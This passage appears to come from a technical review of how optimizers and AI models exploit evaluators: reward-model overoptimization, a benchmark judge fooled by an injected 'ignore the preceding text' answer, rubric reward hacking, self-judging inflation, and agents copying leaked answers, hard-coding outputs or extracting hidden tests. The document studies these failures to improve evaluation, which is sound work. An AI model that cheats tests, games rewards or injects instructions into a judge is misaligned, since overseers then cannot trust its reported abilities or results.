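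Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. The size of the language model mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Penalizing divergence during training had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

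The effect on a single question is more erratic than averages show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and out of 30,000, it was a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55).

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. That variant alone can't explain why the true score eventually falls, because a normally distributed goal with independent normal noise would always rise with the proxy. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, as optimized answers drift away from those the proxy was trained on. Causal Goodhart would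 look like the regressional kind in these curves. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, since their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may break down for models that can.

This reading is plausible, but the curves alone don't establish it. Errors that are heavy-tailed or that depend on quality could also make the gold score fall. The experiment also treats the gold model's labels as the goal, so it leaves out the error that arises because real people's choices can differ from what they want.

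### Is a reward model's error a sampling error?

A reward model learns from a finite sample of labels, so part of its error should shrink as the sample grows. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the number of labeled comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxy reward models were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold scores after optimization and a smaller drop from the peak.

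Training the proxy on new labels reduced its loss more than repeating old ones. A proxy that guesses has a loss of 0.693 (ln 2) on held-out comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which took as many training steps as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655.

So part of the error is sampling error, but the sample is the set of labels L, and not the holdout S. Let M_L be the metric defined by a reward model trained on L, and M_∞ the metric that the same kind of model would learn from unlimited labels of the same kind. Then

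M_L(f) − G(f) = [M_L(f) − M_∞(f)] + [M_∞(f) − G(f)]

The difference M_L − M_∞ comes from chance features of the labels L, which an optimizer can exploit much as the majority-vote attack exploits chance features of S. The difference M_∞ − G remains with any number of labels. With the same 90,000 labels, small proxies failed sooner than large ones, which suggests that this second difference matters too. But small and large models can also use the same labels differently, so the experiment doesn't measure the two differences separately.

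For a developer who scores candidates with a finished reward model, both bracketed terms are part of the proxy gap. The chance features of L are fixed in the reward model before the first query, so they affect scores on new and old prompts alike. Limiting feedback from the holdout protects S but does not correct errors that come from L. If a gain comes only from the chance features of L, a second reward model trained on separate labels should not reproduce it, but the two models can still share errors of the type M_∞ − G.

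Labels on the original model's answers provide little information about the unusual answers that optimization eventually produces, so developers often collect new labels during training and update the reward model. If they split the total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts a gold score β · d · ln k higher than that of a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the single-round score. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when rounds become very short. New labels don't reduce the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart, which is part of α.

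### A constant answer that wins benchmarks

When the judge is a language model, a developer needs no reward model, and the exploits can be much cruder. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which give the same answer to every question, on three benchmarks judged by a version of GPT-4. In one of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model.

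Answers that asked for a good grade, such as "Pick me!", won less than 1% of the comparisons. The successful answer imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. It contained an instruction to ignore the preceding text, then a fake instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty answers. The judge treated the empty answers as the ones to compare. Because they were identical, it tended to choose the first, which carried the null model's label. This handwritten version had a win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for answer length. The researchers then added a prefix, tuned by random search on a few instructions from a different, public dataset.

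| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model (before October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model gives the same answer to every question, so it cannot memorize answers to particular test cases. A search could still overfit by picking the constant answer that scores best on the test set, but the prefix was tuned on other instructions. For a candidate independent of the 805 test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.8 points around the uncorrected win rate. Human judges would presumably never prefer an answer that ignores the question, so G is about zero and the proxy gap is about 0.77. The length correction was meant to remove one bias, but it raised the null model's score by almost ten points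 because its answer was short.

This was a deliberate attack on one judge, and a filter for text that imitates the judge's prompt would probably stop it. The attack shows how large the proxy gap can be when the sampling gap is negligible, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary training finds such exploits.

### Training against a judge with a known bias

The effects of optimizing against a biased evaluator are hard to study with a real judge, which has many biases at once and no correct score to compare against. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias themselves. In rubric-based training, a judge scores a model's answers against a written list of criteria, the rubric, and the model learns from the scores. They used two judges, both built on the language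 model Qwen3.5-27B. The clean judge applied the rubric, and the biased judge checked only whether the answer had a particular feature. The training reward was the clean score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present. This bonus is large, since they counted a task as completed if its clean score exceeded 0.5.

The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks (the VerInstruct dataset) and on health questions (HealthBench). In separate runs, they gave a reward bonus for one of four features: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the format in the health questions. The researchers suspect these features were too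 rare in the model's answers for training to find them.

They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the gap between reward and clean score and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that answers with the feature were more likely than others to complete the task, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely.

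| Training tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | None (clean judge) | – | – | 33.3 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
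| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | None (clean judge) | – | – | 47.4 |

The benchmark is IFBench for the instruction-following runs and HealthBench for the health runs. Before training, the model scored 31.7 and 42.8.

Within each set of tasks, exploitation began earlier when the feature had accompanied good answers. This may be because training reinforces such a feature along with the behaviour that earns the clean score, so the feature becomes common early, which is how causal Goodhart begins. But self-praise, the feature that took longest to appear, led to the lowest benchmark score in both sets.

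Once a model had found a feature, how quickly it exploited that feature depended on how easily it could produce it. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for the special format, it complied in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format was the only exploit that spread slowly. Both patterns held when the bonus was 1.0 or 0.3 instead of 0.5.

The clean judge is a better measure but still imperfect, since it is the same kind of language model and has its own biases. Lower scores on separate benchmarks support its finding that quality suffered, but not every benchmark score fell. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, while the model trained with the clean judge scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing model favors some of the same features.

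### Self-play against a judge without an answer key

The researchers supplied the bias in the experiment with two judges, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies one that arises by itself when a judge has no correct answer to compare with and must decide whether an answer looks right. A language model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou could measure correctness more reliably because each problem has a known numerical answer, which the model did not see when answering or judging.

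After two rounds of training, the judge passed 93.8% of answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The training had not used these problems, so the sampling gap should be no more than a few points. The proxy gap, the difference between the pass rate and accuracy, was 73.5 points.

If the model's accuracy is a, and the judge passes a share u of the wrong answers and rejects a share v of the correct ones, then

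M − G = (1 − a) · u − a · v

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. The judge in the worked example, which passed 80% of the wrong answers containing a certain phrase, is a special case with v = 0. Training raised u from 0.65 to about 0.91 by changing which wrong answers the model gave. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before, so padding did not explain why they were accepted.

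The limit of 1 − a explains why the gap was small in some settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, short reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, short reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

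Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by requiring answers in a short fixed format and switching off its reasoning mode, which left many wrong answers to exploit. A model that solves most of its tasks has fewer wrong answers to exploit, though developers also train models on tasks at the edge of their ability, where most answers are wrong. The effect also varied between runs of a different model, Gemma-3-12B. Three of five runs showed inflated pass rates with unchanged accuracy, and two showed no inflation.

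A control experiment shows that the judge was responsible. When Zhou kept the training method but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's gap barely changed. Other judges made the same mistakes. Training increased the share of wrong answers accepted by a Llama model from 48% to 57%, and by a larger Qwen model from 57% to 77%. Requiring three judges from different families to agree still let through 55% of wrong answers. Using all three as the training reward made this worse, since the model learned to satisfy them together.

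These judges could often have solved the problems. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, although the candidate's answer was visible throughout. A version of this method that hides the candidate's answer kept the error rate near zero when used as the training reward, but accuracy didn't improve. The method needs a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, writing an answer first reduced the gap for a judge with 8 billion parameters but increased it slightly for one with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

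The programming test involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself, and Zhou ran hidden tests on the program it rated best. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the true pass rate. With 16, the gap was 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. So a large proxy gap can appear even without adaptive optimization.

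### Prompt optimization in a contract-review system

Developers can also rewrite a model's instructions without changing the model itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops in which one language model rewrote the instructions and another judged the results, mostly for reviewing contracts and compliance documents. The paper is a field report by the engineer who ran the system, based on small test suites and single runs, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

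The most dramatic score came from leaked answers, not judge bias. Agents passed all 47 cases in a suite of contract cases by copying the expected answers from saved results of earlier evaluations, which were in their workspace. With the files removed and no tools, the same system passed 68.1%. Wahi noticed because one case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. The same happened on other suites, six of which showed 100% with the files and between 35.3% and 88.9% without them.

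The judge correctly found that the answers matched the expected ones, but the evaluation violated the condition that a candidate gets information about the sample only through its scores. The agents would have nothing to copy on new contracts without saved answers, so the 31.9 points are mainly a sampling gap, like that of a candidate that stores the answers to S. The suite is also small, with 47 cases, so the 95% margin around 68.1% is about 20 points even for a system that had never seen them.

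Other failures in Wahi's report are proxy gaps. One judge, which compared the agents' explanations with those of human reviewers, favoured certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the instructions so that every explanation began with a passage full of these terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agents' precision in finding defects did not improve.

In another case, the optimizer was improving the judge itself, which rated software on a scale from 1 to 5. It replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The program that collected the ratings could then no longer read the judge's output and silently entered a 3 each time. Human ratings are on average closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system accepted the change.

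The judge was also overfit to a small sample. One version agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 software directories used for tuning but on only 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Part of this drop may come from the change in raters, since people rated the 15 and a language model tuned to imitate them rated the rest.

Errors in reference labels can also bias the evaluator and mislead the optimizer. In one case, a bug in the program that loaded the human decisions marked some contracts as compliant when reviewers had judged them noncompliant. Agents then lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from their instructions.

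*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares such prompt edits with training and best-of-n sampling, using mathematics and published results but no new experiments. A prompt edit is easy to read, but its effect is hard to predict, and it applies to every later input. The analysis also shows that a method's vulnerability depends on where the evaluator's errors lie, so distance from the original model doesn't rank methods by vulnerability. If an exploit already occurs in a tenth of the outputs, a model that always uses it can diverge from the original by only 2.3. If the exploit occurs once in a million outputs, the divergence is at least 13.8, which is more than best-of-60,000 can reach. Zhou's judge accepted most wrong answers from the start, so training did not have to move the model far.

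### Both gaps in one evaluation

Public evaluations can contain both gaps at once. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, but they also tested the effect of this selection with simulations and their own private submissions.

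Publishing only the best of 27 ratings creates a sampling gap because the highest rating probably benefited from chance, an effect called the winner's curse. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen version would tend to lower its rating, and publishing all 27 ratings would let readers correct for the selection.

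Llama 4's entry on the public leaderboard was a version tuned for a conversational style that voters liked. That advantage is part of M, so more votes would confirm it. If the goal is a model that gives better answers, the extra votes for style are a proxy gap. Meta also released a different version from the one on the leaderboard, so even a perfect measure of the leaderboard version would not have described the model people could download. Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee that the two versions matched.

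Training on the site's data has a less obvious effect. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in training from 0 to 70% raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the Arena. But the model may have learned to handle the kinds of prompts that visitors enter, which would be a real gain in M and would also appear on new prompts from the same visitors. Whether G also improved depends on how well those prompts represent what other users need, which a test set from the Arena can't measure.

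The choice of scoring rule alone can change a result by more than sampling error does. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

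| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only the uncertainty under one scoring rule. Changing the rule moves the estimate by a factor of at least 24, and both other estimates lie outside that interval. More tasks would narrow each interval but would not show which rule gives the estimate closest to the model's real ability.

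Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but any cheating that METR missed would raise that estimate. Leaving the attempts out removes data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

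METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR also notes that the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the measured difference may come from the test's design.

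## Do held-out checks reveal that an evaluator is being exploited?

Whether a held-out check exposes an exploited evaluator depends on what the developer holds out. Four choices are common, and they catch different errors.

| What the developer holds out | What the check can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, scored by the same evaluator | The sampling gap | Every mistake that the evaluator repeats on new inputs |
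| New tests or configurations | Candidates that fit only the cases the search measured | Weaknesses that the old and new tests share |
| Scores from an independent evaluator | The proxy gap, where the two evaluators make different mistakes | Mistakes that both evaluators make |
| Cases that the optimizer itself produces, with trusted scores | Mistakes that the evaluator makes only where the search leads | Mistakes in the trusted scores, and cases that a stronger search would reach |

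Take the judge that passes 80% of the wrong answers containing the phrase "I have double-checked this result". Suppose the candidates answer half the questions correctly and, before any optimization, use the phrase in one of every 200 wrong answers. An expert who regrades a random sample of these answers will agree with the judge 99.8% of the time. After a search has put the phrase into every answer, the two will agree only 60% of the time. The expert can therefore expose the problem, but only by grading answers from the end of the search.

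*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes another group's experiments in which language model agents searched for better training methods. The agents found shortcuts in the data, such as favouring the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem, that also scored well on the held-out split. They also submitted both possible labels for a held-out example and compared the scores to work out which was right. A fresh sample would expose the label trick, because it gave the agents information about particular examples, but would not expose the shortcuts.

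### Hidden tests for coding agents

Coding agents write a program, run some tests and revise the program until the tests pass. A developer can hide some tests from the agent to check whether the program solves the problem or only passes the visible tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) studied how well this works in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of 154 hard contest problems. For each one, the agent received the problem statement, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and could edit all three. The researchers held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

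On 145 of the problems the tests were sound. Here are the results for Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4, converted from percentages to counts:

| Type of solution | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |

A heuristic solution has some structure but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, it may solve small cases by brute force and print 0 for all large ones. Six heuristic solutions passed the visible tests, and three of these also passed the hidden tests. No hard-coded solution to a sound problem passed all the tests, either for this agent or for the two others examined in the same way, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

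The three heuristics passed the hidden tests because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. The researchers drew the hidden cases at random from the same list as the visible ones, so if the list has few hard cases, both sets will have few. If we treat the list as a sample from all the cases its writers might have included, hidden tests measure only the sampling gap, and a flaw in how the writers chose cases is part of the proxy gap. Ten hidden cases are also too few to detect rare failures reliably, since a program that fails on 5% of such cases has about a 60% chance of passing all ten.

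Hidden tests also produce false positives. Two legitimate solutions by Claude Code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one because they were too slow. Two of its three hard-coded solutions failed the visible tests, so a researcher who examines only solutions that pass would miss those two.

The tests for the other nine problems were faulty. Some accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the 145 problems with sound tests. Three of the four hard-coded programs failed at least one hidden test, and the fourth passed them all, but nine problems are too few for a reliable rate.

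The researchers had more success with language models that read the problem and the submitted code. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no known cheating. This check is based on how a program works, so it doesn't depend on which test cases the list contains. The human reviewers examined the solutions that some check had flagged but only a sample of the others, so there may be cases that every check missed. Gabor and colleagues also note that language models have done worse as judges in other studies with larger code bases.

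### Unseen configurations for GPU programs

Gallego's experiments on programs for graphics processors gave feedback too detailed for the bit-counting bound to be useful, but they had another safeguard. For each of the 22 tasks, the search measured speed on three configurations, which are settings such as the grid size, the modulus used in the arithmetic or the distribution of the input data. The instructions required programs to work for any allowed configuration. After 10 to 15 rounds of search, Gallego ran the final program on a fourth configuration that the search had never tried.

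With three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), 65 searches produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations. On the unseen configuration, 16 of the 53 (30%) gave wrong results or failed to reach a 5% gain. An audit of the 16 found four causes:

| Cause | Failures | Example | Speed-up, measured configurations | Speed-up, unseen configuration |
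|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning for the measured configurations | 9 | A shortcut for polynomials of degree 2, which all the measured cases used | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| A mistake in code that the search never ran | 2 | A wrong constant in the arithmetic for a different number system | 36.5× | Wrong results |
| A method suited to the measured cases | 3 | A way of handling memory conflicts that works for evenly spread data but not for skewed data | 6.87× | 1.02× |
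| No room for improvement | 2 | Memory bandwidth limits the old and new programs equally | 1.40× | 1.01× |

None of the prompts asked the models to cheat. The models received speeds for three configurations, and the search kept whatever raised those speeds. The failures are better described as a proxy gap than as bad luck in sampling, because the score covered three configurations when the instructions asked for all of them, and measuring the same three again would have given nearly the same results.

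In most of these programs, a reader could find the tuning by looking for conditions that test the configuration, but the program with Claude Opus 4.7's worst slowdown had no such condition. That program, written for a cryptographic task, rewrote a shared routine and ran 2.10 times as fast on the measured configurations. The unseen configuration used the routine five times as often, the processor ran out of fast storage, and the program ran at 0.34 times the original speed. The model's reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned that configuration, and only running the program on it exposed the problem.

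The instructions for three tasks accidentally named the unseen configuration, and four winning programs contained a branch written specifically for it. In one of these tasks, Gemini's program had a fast path for the hash function that Gallego planned to use as the test, and it ran 15.7 times as fast on that function. The 37 programs that passed include these four, although the check no longer measured whether they worked in general.

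To test the leak's effect, Gallego reran the three tasks with each model, once with the original instructions, which disclosed the unseen configuration, and once with that configuration removed from them. In the nine runs with the leak, four winners had a special branch for the unseen configuration. The winners of the four matching runs without the leak had no such branch, but three of them were still 11 to 20 times as fast as the original program on the unseen configuration. About as many programs passed with the leak (seven of nine) as without it (eight of nine).

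The fourth was GPT-5.5's program for a lattice cryptography task. Its speed-up on the unseen configuration fell from 2.31× to 0.68× when Gallego removed the leak, and he attributes the fall to the missing special branch. But he ran each condition only once, and the other two models did better on this task without the leak, although neither used a special branch in either condition. One went from wrong results to 2.29×, and the other from 0.54× to 2.17×. With so much variation between runs, a single fall is weak evidence of how much the leak inflated the result. The experiment shows more clearly that models use a disclosed test when they can.

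Hiding a configuration doesn't help much if there are only a few likely choices. In one run without the leak, GPT-5.5 still wrote special code for a range of widths that included the hidden one, a standard size in its field. It tuned the code for every width, so the program worked well. A hidden setting is harder to anticipate if it comes from a large range. Suppose that a program can treat at most L named configurations specially, that this changes a score by at most σ, and that no configuration has a probability above μ. Gallego proves that the average overstatement on N randomly drawn cases is then at most

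2σL · √(μ/N)

For 128 named configurations, 2,048 cases and 100,000 equally likely settings, this is 0.018σ. The theorem covers only programs that recognize individual configurations, not methods that suit the general shape of the measured data, such as the one that failed on skewed data.

Gallego presents the study as evidence that the problem exists and of how it arises, and does not claim a precise rate. He used one type of chip and ran one search for each task and model. When he repeated three of the searches with Claude Opus 4.7, one reproduced a clean success, one failed on the unseen configuration again but through a different shortcut, and one found no faster program. A language model assigned the causes in the table, and a second one, which did not see those assignments, agreed on 15 of 21 programs. The 53 wins are not independent, because models shared tasks, but even if they were,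 a failure rate of 30% would have a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 44%.

### A robot planner with an accurate scorer

Hidden tests and configurations check the candidate. A developer can also check the evaluator, usually by holding out some of the labels it should predict. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows that an evaluator can do well on this check and still steer a search to very poor candidates.

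They studied simulated robots whose planner relies on a learned reward model, called the scorer. People, or a program that imitated them, compared pairs of short recordings of a robot and chose the better one. Bakshi and Bose trained a small neural network on these comparisons and kept back 10% of the pairs. The scorer's held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs that it puts in the right order. At each moment, the planner then works as follows:

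1. It takes a plan from an imitation policy, which has learned to act from recorded behaviour.
2. It adds random noise to make 256 variants of the plan, called proposals, each 20 steps long.
3. It simulates every proposal and scores it.
4. It gives each proposal a weight proportional to exp(score/λ), averages the proposals with these weights, and carries out the first action of the average.

A lower λ puts more weight on the highest-scoring proposals, so the search optimizes the score more strongly. Because the robots were simulated, Bakshi and Bose could also compute the true return, which is the total true reward over a run and which the planner had no access to. The true return corresponds to G, and the scorer's total corresponds to M.

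| Task and labels | Imitation policy, no search | Gentle search (λ = 3) | Hard search (λ = 0.01) | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping robot, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
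| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With human labels, hard search lowered the true return by 76%, from 898 to 216, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Without search, the imitation policy opened it every time. The scorer behind this failure had a held-out accuracy of 0.97, the highest of all the scorers, which ranged down to 0.75. On the hopping robot, the scorer does not cause all of the loss. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead, and even with the true reward, hard search often made the robot fall later on.

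Search didn't always do harm. On the window-opening task, it raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 simulated labels, harder search also stopped doing harm on the drawer task, but it still cut the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

The held-out pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs. For the drawer, these range from competent to very noisy behaviour, so many pairs are easy to tell apart. The planner instead ranks 256 variations on a single competent plan. The drawer scorer with 500 labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return across the planner's proposals. By contrast, the hopping robot's scorer had a correlation of 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals.

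For gentle search, Bakshi and Bose derive that the gain in true return is proportional to the correlation across proposals. This prediction matched the measured slope to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings. Held-out accuracy was a much poorer guide. A scorer that used camera images had an accuracy of 0.87 and one that received exact positions had 0.88, but hard search opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs with the image scorer and 11 of 20 with the position scorer.

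The human labels had a second weakness. The labeller could not decide 55 of the 300 pairs, so the 97.6% agreement with the true ranking covers only the other 245. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. But when they dropped the 55 undecided pairs and put the rest in their true order, the drawer never opened. The planner needed information about the close comparisons that the labels left out.

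Search also changes which situations the robot encounters. With simulated labels on the drawer, the arm moved into a corner of the workspace that the recordings never showed and that the scorer rated highly. The scorer's estimate of the run rose while the true return fell, which Bakshi and Bose interpret as extremal Goodhart. With human labels, and on the plate, the scorer's own estimate of the completed run fell under harder search. They think the planner chose plans that looked good at the time but did not hold up at the next step. A developer could in principle notice such a fall without access to the true reward, but would have no similar warning when the arm moved into the corner, where the estimate rose.

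Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped. When Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget on runs the planner had produced, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Who checks these cases also matters. The researcher who had labelled the training pairs also compared 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. A planner that set its search strength from these comparisons relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's comparisons, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. A shared bias may explain some of this, but so may ties, since both researchers rated about 70% of the pairs equal. After a correction for ties, the planner also succeeded in all 10 runs with the first researcher's comparisons.

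The evidence comes from simulations with small networks, and most results average only ten runs. The two researchers provided the human drawer and plate labels themselves. Their explanations of what the planner was doing are interpretations, but they directly measured the gap between accuracy on held-out pairs and ranking of proposals.

### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

A similar gap appears when a language model judge picks the best of several answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the reference scores included in the data. The correlation over all answers was 0.47, which developers might take as a sign that the judge is good enough to use.

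The judge then chose the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Landesberg measured the result by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieved:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choice.

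Most of the overall correlation reflects differences between prompts. Some prompts lead to weaker answers from every model, and the judge's scores follow these differences, but they don't help it choose among answers to one prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. We can split the overall correlation into a part from each source. The part from within prompts is the within-prompt correlation multiplied by the square roots of the two remaining shares of variance:

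0.27 · √(0.26 · 0.19) = 0.06

Only about 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from the ability that best-of-n sampling uses. Even that small signal is hard to exploit because the judge gave only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties.

A developer can make such a judge look better by choosing an easier test. Each prompt also had a deliberately bad answer, which Landesberg left out of the main analysis. Including these answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. The robot scorer's held-out pairs may have been too easy in the same way.

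In one test on 7,000 pairs, asking for a direct comparison of two answers cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In a stricter test that used four answers and counted all the computation, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Landesberg also tried five judges on 500 prompts. All had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, but the best, GPT-5.2, still reached 0.70 within prompts and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain. A judge can therefore be good enough for this purpose, but its overall correlation is a poor test of whether it is.

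Landesberg's experiments use a fixed judge and a single round of selection, so they show a judge that brings little benefit, not an optimizer exploiting one. The reference scores are also imperfect measures of quality. Bakshi and Bose tested selection among more candidates with a robot verifier trained on 500 simulated comparisons. On the drawer task, using the verifier to pick the best of 16 noisy actions did worse than taking a single noisy action at random, with a return of 530 compared with 755.

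### Repairs that look the same in every audit

Developers who find a bias in a reward model often try to remove it. If the model favours long answers, they can subtract a length penalty and test the repaired model on an audit distribution, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score on such a test can guarantee the repair worked.

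One way to judge a repair to a reward model is to compare a language model trained against the original reward model with one trained against the repaired version. The judgment depends on whether the true reward changes and whether the repair shifts another feature irrelevant to quality, such as a confident tone.

| True reward after the repair | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
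|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The theorem constructs four situations that have the same audit distribution, reward model, repair and true reward, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. Every score that a developer could compute on the audit distribution, including one that uses the true reward, is identical in all four. Yet training leads to a different outcome in each: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

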